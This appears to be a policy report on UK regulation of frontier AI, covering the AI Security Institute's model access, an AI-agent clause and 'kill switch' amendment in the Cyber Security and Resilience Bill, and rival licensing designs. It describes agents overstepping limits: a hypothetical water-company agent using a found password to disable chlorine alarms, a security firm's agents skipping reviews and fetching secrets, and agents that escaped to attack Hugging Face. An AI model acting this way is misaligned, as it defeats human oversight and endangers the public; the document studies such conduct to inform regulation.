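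How much access AISI lost is also uncertain. Mythos 5.1 is the only model it is publicly known to have gone without. OpenAI and Anthropic released further models on 22 September but did not answer ITPro's questions about access, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers never confirmed a wider loss.

Narayan announced the return of access on 12 October in his speech at Imperial College London, a day after the *Telegraph* reported it. He said that the government had worked with the American government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to the published text quoted in the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He mentioned talks at the United Nations and at a gathering of developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between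 the Politico report and the restoration of access, but the gap in access to Anthropic's models had already lasted almost six weeks.

Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example did not show that those two companies were sharing again. The December results are better evidence, at least for OpenAI, because AISI could hardly have tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled without OpenAI's help.

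The government did not publish an agreement with Washington, and Narayan did not claim to have a permanent one. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report.

### Would legal powers secure access?

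Compulsory testing has an obvious attraction after these two episodes. Google released a model that AISI had not seen, and Anthropic withheld another at a time when Washington wanted first sight of new models. AISI had no right to insist on access in either case. Sunak told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but the arrangement he created allows them to refuse to submit their models for testing. In the House of Commons letter of 4 September, Dame Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face. His statement three days later did not propose replacing them.

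A legal duty would also treat competitors alike. A developer that gives AISI several weeks with a model may lose time to a rival that gives it none, and this pressure grows as the companies race one another. The duty would also make AISI more independent. At present, if AISI publishes a result that embarrasses a company, it still has to ask that company for access to its next model. There is no sign that this has silenced AISI, which has published many unwelcome findings, including the failure of every safeguard it tested, but outsiders cannot check the findings it has not published.

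De Zoete argued for testing by consent in the same letter to Byrne. In a passage quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, he wrote that "the trusted relationships AISI holds" allowed it to test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry. Much of what AISI gets from these relationships would be difficult to write into a statute. Developers provide versions of their models without safeguards, have their engineers explain odd results, and fix weaknesses without arguing over whether the law requires it. A company under compulsion might send its lawyers instead, hand over only what the statute listed, or launch later in Britain.

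This is a real cost, but De Zoete showed that trust is useful, not that a legal power would destroy it. The Bank of England can compel banks to hand over information, yet its supervisors still talk to them constantly and usually get what they need by asking. When Kyle promised in 2024 to make the testing agreements binding, he said they were working well. If AISI kept a legal power in reserve for a company that refused or delayed, its dealings with the others need not change.

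The American request is a much harder problem for supporters of compulsory testing. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google offered to British users from the start, but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic supplied only to American organisations. If the White House turned its request into a legal ban, a developer could obey both governments only by staying out of the British market. The model would then not be sold in Britain, but the British government would not know what attackers elsewhere could do with it.

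According to Inc. Russia's summary of AISI's November letter to the Prime Minister, companies increasingly use their most capable models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. AISI planned to draft voluntary standards on monitoring such models and on openness about automated research. A right to test models before release would come too late to cover this internal use, as testing under the present agreements can.

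Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that only legislation could compel the companies to give early access, but they would rather make AISI less dependent on it. They suggest that AISI help British testing firms grow, set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and develop ways to verify what AI systems and agents have done. AISI's work on open-weight models shows that it can learn a good deal without anyone's permission. But the firms it helped would still need permission to test an unreleased model, and they would have less influence than a government when asking for it.

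The case for a legal power is therefore strongest for models that developers plan to sell in Britain, and for those models the risk to trust looks manageable. For a model that an American company keeps in the United States, AISI would still need the developer's agreement and, in practice, the US government's. Peers have since proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give the institute its own powers.

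## The AI agent clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to protect essential services from cyber attack. The bill at first contained nothing specific about AI. In October 2026 the government added a clause on AI agents that escape human oversight or control, which is the closest it has come to legislating on the dangers of advanced models. The clause mostly lets ministers make rules later, and those rules may never apply to the companies that train the models.

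### The NIS Regulations

The bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (NIS Regulations), which the UK made to implement an EU directive and kept after Brexit. The regulations cover operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure that meet certain size thresholds. A water company, for example, is covered if it supplies at least 200,000 people. The regulations also cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services, except for the smallest providers.

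These organisations must take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect the computer systems their services depend on, and must report serious incidents within 72 hours. Twelve regulators enforce the rules, each in its own field, and can impose fines of up to £17 million. For instance, the Information Commission supervises cloud services, and the Drinking Water Inspectorate oversees water companies in England on behalf of ministers.

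The NIS Regulations do not mention AI, but they already apply to some uses of it. If a water company connects an AI model to its pumps, the model becomes part of the systems that the company must protect. The model's developer has no duty under the Regulations merely because it trained the model.

### What the bill adds

The version introduced on 12 November 2025, the date given in UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025), widened the NIS Regulations in several ways:

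- Data centres above a certain electrical capacity become essential services.
- Large and medium managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT, come under regulation. A minister told the Lords that their deep access to customers' systems makes them attractive to attackers, according to Westminster Brief.
- Regulators can designate a company as a critical supplier if essential or digital services depend on it.
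- Organisations must give first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours.

The bill also raises the maximum fine to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It covers data centres and managed service providers that serve Britain even if they are not established there, as Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains. This matters for AI because many of the companies that host or supply models are American.

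The bill would also change the definition of an incident to include an event "capable of having" a harmful effect on a system, so an organisation might have to report an attack that it stopped. Baroness Neville-Jones wanted to replace those words with "likely to have", according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Her wording would spare companies from reporting remote possibilities but give regulators less warning of unfamiliar faults, and getting that warning is the main reason to collect reports about AI agents.

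### From a reporting amendment to a "kill switch"

The first attempt to write AI into the bill was a modest one. On 5 February 2026 Ben Spencer, the Conservative technology spokesman, proposed an amendment to require incident reports to record whether an autonomous or adaptive AI system had failed in a way not seen before in the sector concerned. The amendment, which appears in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), included failures caught before they did damage. The government resisted it because the bill was "technology-agnostic", meaning its duties apply whatever technology causes the incident.

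That is a good reason not to write a separate security duty for every new kind of software, but a weaker reason not to ask what kind of software failed, because a regulator that receives ten reports of "unauthorised changes" cannot tell whether AI agents made all ten.

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed a much more drastic clause, which the press called a "kill switch". He had made it public by May, and MPs had it before them when they debated the bill in June. In an emergency, it would have let the Secretary of State shut down an AI system or a whole data centre that threatened people's lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that data centres would have had to install equipment for this purpose and hold regular exercises. The government would have had to give as much notice as possible,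 and operators could have challenged the decision in the High Court.

Eleven MPs backed the proposal, including John McDonnell on the Labour left and the former Conservative science minister George Freeman. The campaign group Control AI also supported it. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) describes the powers as a "last resort" and requires reports on dangers including attacks by autonomous systems and the development of superintelligent AI.

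A shutdown power is most useful if the dangerous system runs in Britain and in one known place. Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, gave two such cases: criminals using British data centres for attacks, and a company developing superintelligence in Britain. The power would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them abroad, and it would do little about an open-weight model with copies in several countries. Closing a data centre could also cut off hospitals and banks that use it. The power could still help in an extreme emergency, but it would need careful limits, and other rules would have to cover the more common incidents.

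The government did not endorse the clause, and the bill went to the Lords without it after the Commons debate on 16 June. That day MPs voted 255 to 77 against a proposal for a strategy on Britain's reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

### What the Lords proposed

Peers took up the subject after the Hugging Face attack in July. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's list of digital services, alongside search engines. She called it a probing amendment, which peers use to make a minister explain what a bill means. The amendment would have given developers that sell access to a model in Britain security and reporting duties much like those of a cloud company. It would have been the most direct way to bring developers into the bill, though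 those duties concern the security of the service, not whether the model is safe to release.

Other amendments concerned the AI Security Institute (AISI). Lord Tarassenko, an engineering professor, wanted digital service providers to follow guidance from AISI and the data protection regulator when they relied on AI. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) also refers to a proposed clause on AISI's "standards, inspection and enforcement powers". It would have turned AISI from a research body that tests AI models with developers' consent into something close to a regulator.

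Lord Birt, a former director-general of the BBC, proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience to replace the divided system of regulators. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, he thought the bill left out too much of the economy, so the office could also have recommended bringing new industries under the rules. The attacks on Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover give his argument some support, since neither clothes shops nor car factories are essential services under the NIS Regulations. The bill might still have helped Marks & Spencer indirectly, because the attackers reportedly got in through another company, and the bill regulates many IT suppliers.

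At the start of September the minister refused to bring AI developers into the bill's scope, in keeping with the government's argument in February that the bill should not single out a technology. Mondaq reported that some in government also did not want an omnibus bill, and that ministers rejected the idea of a single regulator. The omnibus objection has some merit. Rules on whether a model can help someone design a biological weapon, for example, do not fit naturally in a bill about the security of computer systems, and adding them could have delayed protections that hospitals and power companies needed anyway.

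### The government's own clause

The government then changed its position on AI agents, but not on AI developers in general. On 12 October, the day of his speech at Imperial College, Narayan told MPs in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their technology. The government tabled its AI agent clause on 19 October, and the Lords reportedly agreed to it on 26 October.

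The clause applies when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent leads to a cyber security incident. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government wants to find out how such incidents happen and prevent a repeat. Ministers could make regulations that allow officials to demand information, enter premises, have AI systems tested, and fine those who do not comply. Both Houses would have to approve the regulations under the affirmative procedure, and the government has promised to consult industry first.

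The clause leaves its main definitions to those regulations. Ministers would decide which systems count as AI agents and how much human supervision must fail before control counts as lost. A flexible definition is sensible because one written in 2026 might not fit the agents of 2029. But it means Parliament has agreed to powers of entry and fining without knowing whom they will affect. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had already tried to require at least eight weeks of public consultation before ministers made certain regulations under the bill.

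The government's factsheet on the clause, *Agentic AI resilience measures* (updated on 3 November), says the measures are not a general framework for regulating AI. The clause supports that reading, because it would apply only if an AI agent caused a cyber security incident. A company could train a model that gives expert advice on explosives and release it untested without the clause applying.

### An agent at a water company

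Suppose a water company that supplies 600,000 people uses an AI agent to run its pumps as cheaply as possible. A British software firm built the agent on an American developer's model and manages it remotely. The agent is allowed to move pumping to hours when electricity is cheap, but not to interfere with the chlorine system. One night, low-chlorine alarms keep interrupting its schedule. It finds an engineer's password in a maintenance file and uses it to switch off the alarms. Poorly treated water reaches customers for five hours before a technician notices.

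The water company already has a duty to protect its systems, and it probably breached that duty by leaving the password where the agent could find it. At present, it might argue that it need not report the incident under the NIS Regulations, because the reporting test depends mainly on whether the service continued, and the water supply was never interrupted. Separate rules on water quality would still require a report. Under the bill, the company would probably have to notify its regulator within 24 hours, because someone or something had interfered with a system that keeps the water safe.

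That report might say only that an engineer's password had been used to turn off an alarm. The new clause is meant to help officials find out what else happened. Its planned powers would let them demand the agent's instructions and record of actions, then have someone run it again in a copy of the control system. If the agent also switched the alarms off in the test, officials could warn every other water company that used it. This is the strongest argument for the clause, because no single company could see a pattern that appears across the industry.

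Small changes to the story make it less clear how the law would apply. If the technician had turned the alarms back on within a minute, the incident would have been a near miss. Jack Miller, chief technology officer of the security firm HelmGuard, argues that companies will report near misses voluntarily, if at all. In *Cyber security*, he describes how HelmGuard's own agents changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews, and how one tried to fetch secrets from live systems before the firm's defences stopped it. This happened 50 to 100 steps into a task, where a person was unlikely to look. Miller's firm has a commercial interest in the subject, but a regulator would want to hear about a failed attempt like this before one succeeds.

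The bill's wider definition of an incident may cover some near misses, since an event only has to be capable of causing harm. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) noted that in October the government was still studying how organisations should report near misses. The reporting rules will therefore probably depend on the regulations.

If the water company had given the agent access to everything and asked nobody to watch it, the clause, read literally, might not apply. Miller points out that "you can't lose oversight you never had", so the clause could miss the most careless companies. Ministers could avoid this by defining a loss of oversight to include a failure to arrange any.

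The new clause might not apply if the agent belongs to a criminal. If the criminal told it to switch off the alarms, its operator never lost control of it. The water company lost control of its own systems, but not of an AI agent, so it would have to report an ordinary cyber attack. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), organisations in several sectors have already reported attacks of this kind, which used software to let a model operate conventional hacking tools. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, so the bill's ordinary security duties may do more against these attacks than the AI clause will.

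### Can a developer be a critical supplier?

The American developer in the example would have neither the reporting duty nor the duty to protect the pumps. However, two days before the Lords agreed to the clause, Elle Smith argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) that the clause would give the government power over AI companies anywhere in the world. If an energy company or data centre used a model, or built on an open-weight one, the model's developer could become a critical supplier, and officials could then inspect it or make it test its models.

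Under the bill as the government introduced it, a company can be designated only if it supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the bill regulates and relies on network and information systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must be able to disrupt the regulated service, and the disruption must be likely to have a significant effect on the economy or on daily life in some part of the country. The test does not exclude AI companies or require a supplier to be British.

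A developer can therefore qualify for designation. If a water company bought access to a model directly from its developer and could not run its pumps without it, an outage or security breach at the developer could leave a city short of water. The Drinking Water Inspectorate would have good grounds to designate the developer, unless the company could quickly switch to manual control. A developer whose chatbot only drafted letters to customers would not qualify, however capable its model.

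The direct supply requirement complicates the original example, because the developer sells to the software firm, which then sells to the water company. But the software firm manages the agent remotely and may itself be a regulated managed service provider. If so, the Information Commission could consider designating the developer as a supplier to that firm. Smith's argument could succeed this way, though the regulator would still have to show that a problem at the developer could cause serious disruption.

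Her argument is weakest for open-weight models. A water company that runs one on its own computers does not depend on the developer's systems, and the model will keep working even if the developer goes bankrupt. It is also doubtful that a developer supplies the water company directly by publishing a model for anyone to copy. A firm that hosts or maintains the model for the water company is a much more likely critical supplier.

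An amendment by Lord Ravensdale supports part of Smith's reading. He wanted to stop regulators from designating a company solely because it served one essential operator, and to make them consider how easily customers could replace it. He would have had little need for the amendment if the bill already limited designation to suppliers on which whole industries depended. When he proposed it, the bill could allow a company to be designated because of one important customer.

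So the factsheet and Smith can both be partly right. The bill is not a general framework for AI, because training or releasing a model, even a very dangerous one, does not bring a developer into scope. But a regulator can designate a developer whose service has become essential to a particular customer. Narayan and his colleagues could settle the remaining doubt by stating in the regulations whether the AI clause's powers of entry and testing apply to critical suppliers.

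Designation might also achieve less than Smith fears. One complaint in written evidence to the UK Parliament was that a regulator could designate a critical supplier without matching basic duties. The government planned to set out much of the detail in secondary legislation. The duties would concern the security of the supplier's service, so they would help if hackers broke into the developer's servers, but would not obviously require the developer to retrain a model that ignores instructions. If the developer had no British premises, the regulator would mostly have to rely on fines and demands for documents.

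Smith also worries that developers will keep their models out of Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulatory friction, but Britain had no law aimed at foundation models, so the British figure must reflect other laws, commercial choices or caution about future rules. It still suggests that developers notice small differences between markets, which is a reason to make the designation test predictable.

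Ministers may gain a more powerful way to influence developers without regulating them. During the summer the government proposed letting ministers order an organisation to stop using a supplier's goods or services, or to remove them, if they created a risk to national security. The order would bind the customer, so the supplier's location would not matter. A minister could tell the water company to disconnect the American model but could not use the same order to make the developer repair it. The lost business might still persuade the developer to repair it, especially if other customers received similar orders.

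### The Commons debate and the bill's progress

Smith feared that the Lords debate on 26 October would be the only real chance for either House to examine the AI clause, but MPs also debated it in late November, when the bill returned from the Lords. Dame Chi Onwurah said AI was "putting a booster rocket" under the threat from criminals and hostile states. According to Miller, she asked the minister for an example of an incident that the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

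The minister's difficulty in giving an example shows how little the government had settled about a power it was asking MPs to approve. It does not prove that the clause is useless, since the water company example suggests that suitable cases are not hard to imagine. With a clear example, companies would have known whether the clause was about their own agents, agents that escape from a developer's tests, or both. The difference would matter if an agent like those that entered Hugging Face attacked a British hospital, because only the developer would know how the agent got out.

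When Burnham promised on 30 November to pass the bill, it had not yet become law, and his amendment on government services was still to come. Both Houses must agree on the final text before the bill can receive Royal Assent. Even then, the powers over AI agents will depend on consultation and a further vote in each House on the regulations.

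## Designs for new rules on the most capable models

The AI agent clause applies only after an agent has caused a cyber security incident. Peers, select committees and campaign groups have proposed laws that would apply earlier, while a developer is training a model or deciding whether to release it. Any such law must specify which models or companies it covers, what it requires, who enforces it, what the penalties are, and how it applies to companies abroad. The European Union, California and New York have already made such laws, which provide a baseline for judging how much a British Act would add.

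### The British proposals

Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, the oldest of the proposals, is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher instead of a minister. The first version, of November 2023, fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no later stage. The bill would create an AI Authority to look for gaps between regulators, keep their approaches consistent and accredit independent auditors. In Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024), Holmes denied that he was proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator".

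Labour never published its bill on frontier developers, but Peter Kyle described the idea in February 2024, while still in opposition. Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* reports that companies would have had to tell the government when they planned to develop systems above a certain level of capability, run safety tests with independent oversight, and share the results. In office, Kyle planned to make the companies' existing testing agreements binding. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness complained that ministers meant the bill for "tomorrow's models, not today's", so it would do little about systems such as ChatGPT.

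The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI Act that covers every sector, with heavier duties for riskier systems and one statutory body to oversee them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes a much narrower AI Safety and Security Bill, focused on dangerous models. The bill, which the committee wants in the next parliamentary session, would create a regulator with power over the training and release of these models.

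In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed rules modelled on US drug regulation. Developers of foundation models would have to prove to a regulator, at set stages, that their models are safe, and pay fees towards the cost. The institute also wanted developers to report large training runs to the government.

The strictest proposal, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban superintelligence. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced it in the Commons as a private member's bill in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The details here come from ControlAI's May 2026 draft, which may differ from the bill Sobel introduced.

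### The laws already made elsewhere

The EU AI Act requires every developer that supplies a general-purpose model to the European market to document the model, give information to firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk", the developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

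California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

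| Design or law | Who is covered | Enforcer | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes Bill | Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI | Existing regulators, coordinated by an AI Authority | Left to later regulations |
| Labour's promise | Developers of the "most powerful" models | Never announced | Never announced |
| Human rights committee | All AI, graded by risk | A new statutory AI body | Withdrawal of a risky system |
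| Business committee | Developers of designated high-risk systems | A new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute | Ban on deployment; suspension of a service |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Developers of foundation models | A regulator that approves models | Refusal of approval |
| ControlAI's draft | Anyone who develops superintelligence or its "precursors" in Britain | The Home Secretary | Life imprisonment; fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
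| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The state's attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | The state's attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

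### A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Engineers usually estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying its parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 250 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Outside researchers have estimated that GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took roughly this much compute to train.

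Suppose a Canadian company with annual revenue of $200 million trains such a model in Canada and sells access to it in Britain, Germany, California and New York. The EU AI Act applies in full. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and this one used three times that amount. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that the model is less dangerous than its size suggests. The maximum fine is €15 million, since that is more than 3 per cent of the company's revenue ($6 million).

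Neither American law applies, whatever the company's revenue, because the model was trained with less than a third of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. If the company trained its next model with ten times as much compute, it would become a frontier developer in California, but with revenue below $500 million it would have only the lighter duties. It would have to publish a basic report on the model and disclose critical incidents, but it would not have to write a risk framework or face the $1 million fines, which apply only to large developers. New York's law originally used a test based on the cost of compute, but the state amended it in 2026 to match California's thresholds.

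Most of the British designs leave it unclear whether this model would be covered. Labour never said how powerful a "most powerful" model had to be. The human rights committee would grade systems by risk, and the business committee would have its regulator supervise "designated" high-risk systems, but neither set a numerical threshold. The business committee found that thresholds were missing and left ministers to set them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's scheme would presumably cover the model, but it does not specify how much scrutiny a company of this size should face.

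The Holmes Bill has the opposite problem. It would cover the Canadian company's model without any threshold, but would also require any business that uses AI to appoint an AI officer. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, the text of the 2023 version, requires only that burdens be proportionate. Read literally, the bill would require Count Your Pennies to appoint an AI officer because of its shortlisting tool, and a hairdresser to appoint one because of an automated booking assistant. Ministers could set lighter duties for small firms in the regulations, but the bill does not specify which firms should qualify.

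ControlAI's draft replaces the threshold with a description of what a model can do. It defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The Canadian model almost certainly doesn't meet that definition. But the draft also restricts work on four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. These restrictions could apply to a model of any size if its developer made it markedly better at one of those skills.

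Each approach has a weakness. Training compute is easy to measure and known before a model exists, but better methods let developers achieve the same results with less compute. It also leaves out the computing a model does while answering a question. A revenue test spares small firms but also exempts a start-up that has raised billions and sold nothing. Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger, but the developer may learn the result only after training. The Conservatives' 2024 outline combined compute with capability tests. This was probably the best approach, though the outline gave no number either. The EU comes close to this combination, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it is as capable as those above.

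### From publishing risks to asking permission

The laws in the EU, California and New York require developers to assess the risks of their models and disclose them, but not to get a licence before releasing a model. Large American developers must already comply with at least one of these laws, so a British Act that only required them to publish a safety framework would add little beyond a British penalty for breaking it. The Act would add more if it required developers to report incidents to a British authority, or gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) a right to test models.

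Both select committees would go further. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that the human rights committee suggested requiring prior approval for high-risk systems and banning some uses, such as subliminal techniques. Mondaq reports that the committee also proposed banning the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial superintelligence, with the details to follow a public consultation. Everyone in the supply chain would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* adds that these duties would vary with a company's role and the seriousness of the risk, so the foreign developer in Ms Smith's case could have to do more than the accountancy firm that bought the tool.

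Foundation models are hard to grade by risk because the same model can be used to plan a menu or to reject a job applicant. The EU wrote separate rules for general-purpose models partly for this reason. A British Act based on the human rights committee's report would also need separate rules, because otherwise a developer could say that its model was low-risk until somebody put it to a high-risk use.

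The business committee would deal with this by regulating the developer directly. SCL reports that developers of designated systems would have to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. Foundation models change often, and Ludlam and colleagues point out that developers never release AI in a final version. The regulator would have a permanent backlog if every update counted as material, but if only large updates counted, it might miss a small one like the update that spoiled the hospital summaries in the earlier example.

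ControlAI's draft would make it an offence to develop superintelligence, either on purpose or with reckless disregard for the risk. It would treat work designed to materially improve a precursor skill as helping to develop superintelligence, and the developer's good intentions would be no defence. Read literally, this could criminalise a British security firm that trains a model to find weaknesses in its customers' networks, because attackers use the same skill. Prosecutors might never bring such a case, but directors facing a possible life sentence would be unwise to rely on that.

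### Who would enforce the rules

Holmes would leave enforcement mainly to existing regulators. His AI Authority would coordinate them and supervise the auditors, which fits the sector-led approach, but it would not be a regulator of frontier models. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2025 including establishment of AI Authority* describes similar functions in the 2025 version. The 2023 text lets the Secretary of State change the authority's functions or dissolve it after consultation, so it would have little independence from a hostile minister.

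The human rights committee wants its proposed body to set codes of practice, impose sanctions, test systems before they go on sale and withdraw dangerous ones. Ludlam and colleagues warn that one regulator for every industry could lack specialist knowledge and would need to work closely with existing regulators. This objection has less force against a regulator confined to frontier models. Knowing how a hospital works matters less for judging whether a model can escape from a test, and no existing regulator specialises in that.

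AISI is the obvious source of that expertise, but supporters of new rules disagree about its role. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed making it the regulator. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords in June 2026 that he had drafted a bill to make AISI an independent statutory body, but it was not selected in the private members' bill ballot. According to Parallel Parliament, he feared that a future government could close the institute or change its purpose overnight. Under his bill, AISI would test models and advise ministers, who could then ban a model using powers to amend existing law.

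The business committee would divide the work among three bodies. Ministers would set the limits because they answer to Parliament, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the new regulator would enforce the rules. This would protect the cooperative relations with developers that AISI's director values, since the people testing a model would not also be fining its developer. It would also stop ministers from presenting a political choice as a scientific finding. The main drawback is that the regulator would need its own specialists, who are scarce, to understand AISI's evidence.

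ControlAI would give enforcement to the Home Secretary, who could delegate it to another public body. Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system themselves. They could also forbid the company to watch or record the test, which would help to keep developers from training their models to pass it. The Home Secretary could halt an activity for up to six months at a time if a model's capabilities posed a material risk to national security, even if the company had broken no law.

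### Reaching a company abroad

A developer that supplies a model in the EU must follow the EU's rules wherever it trained the model, and must appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. The Commission can demand documents, have experts test the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Britain could copy this arrangement, but its smaller market would give it less influence over a company that found the rules too burdensome.

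California has a different advantage because many leading developers are based there, within easy reach of its courts. Fewer are within reach of British courts, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Holmes Bill would require anyone involved in training AI to give the authority a record of the data used, but has no provision for a foreign company that refuses. The business committee's proposed power to suspend a service is more practical because a regulator could use it to block access sold in Britain even if the model was hosted in Texas.

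ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* limits its offences to activity in the United Kingdom. It covers a company if a substantial part of the computing, technical work or organisation takes place there, or if the company directs such work from elsewhere. A Canadian company would therefore commit no offence by training a model in Canada, whatever the model could do. It could still sell the model to British customers unless the sale amounted to deploying or operating a superintelligence in Britain. The burden would fall mostly on laboratories in Britain, including DeepMind's, and an American company could avoid most of it by moving its UK-based researchers abroad.

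ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, accepts that a national law cannot stop another country from developing superintelligence, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. The draft would therefore oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban and hold ministerial talks at least twice a year. The business committee also wants an international convention, but says negotiations must not delay protections at home. Not waiting for a treaty makes sense, because a British inspection or reporting duty would be useful even without one.

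### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are hard to regulate under every design. The EU exempts many open-source models from its documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. If the Canadian company published its model's parameters, it would still have to test the model and deal with the dangers. The Commission could order it to take the model off its website but could not recover copies that people had already downloaded.

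A regulator would therefore have to act before publication. The business committee's proposed power to delay or prohibit deployment would allow this, as would the Ada Lovelace Institute's approval stages. Either could work for a company that trains in Britain or needs British customers. A developer in China that publishes a model for free may have no British office or revenue. A regulator could order British websites to stop hosting the model, but a determined user could still download it from elsewhere.

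ControlAI's draft lets a court order the destruction of a model after a conviction. The order works only if the developer is caught before the model's parameters spread. The draft also requires large suppliers of computing power to keep records of their customers, which might reveal a dangerous training run in a British data centre before that happens.

### Models that never leave the laboratory

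A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The EU's duties apply mainly to models that a company supplies to the market, so they largely don't cover a model that an American laboratory keeps for its own research. California goes further by requiring large frontier developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

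Even so, California might not have learned of the Hugging Face attack through this law. A loss of control must cause death or injury to meet its definition of a reportable incident. An incident that causes neither can still count if the model deceived its developer to get round controls, provided this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A British law could usefully require a report whenever a model breaks into a system outside the company, whether or not anyone is hurt.

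The business committee has proposed a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, and wants safeguards to apply throughout development. In principle, this would cover a company's internal use of a model, but the regulator would first have to know that the model existed. Labour's 2024 idea of requiring companies to notify the government before developing a powerful system would have helped the regulator find out. That duty could be based on planned training compute, even if later decisions depended on capability tests.

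ControlAI's draft bans outright the internal use of AI systems that carry out AI research with substantial independence. A system counts as substantially independent unless a person has specified or approved its aims and methods before each important stage. The ban is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, and unlike a rule on sales, it applies before there is a product. But a company could have an employee approve each stage without understanding it. The human rights committee made a similar point about automated decisions in general, and wants the person involved to have enough information and independence to question the result.

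### The government's replies

No published reply to the human rights committee had been found by early December, about three weeks after the deadline. According to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, Sobel had already accused ministers of lacking urgency and warned that if they waited, they would recognise growing risks too late.

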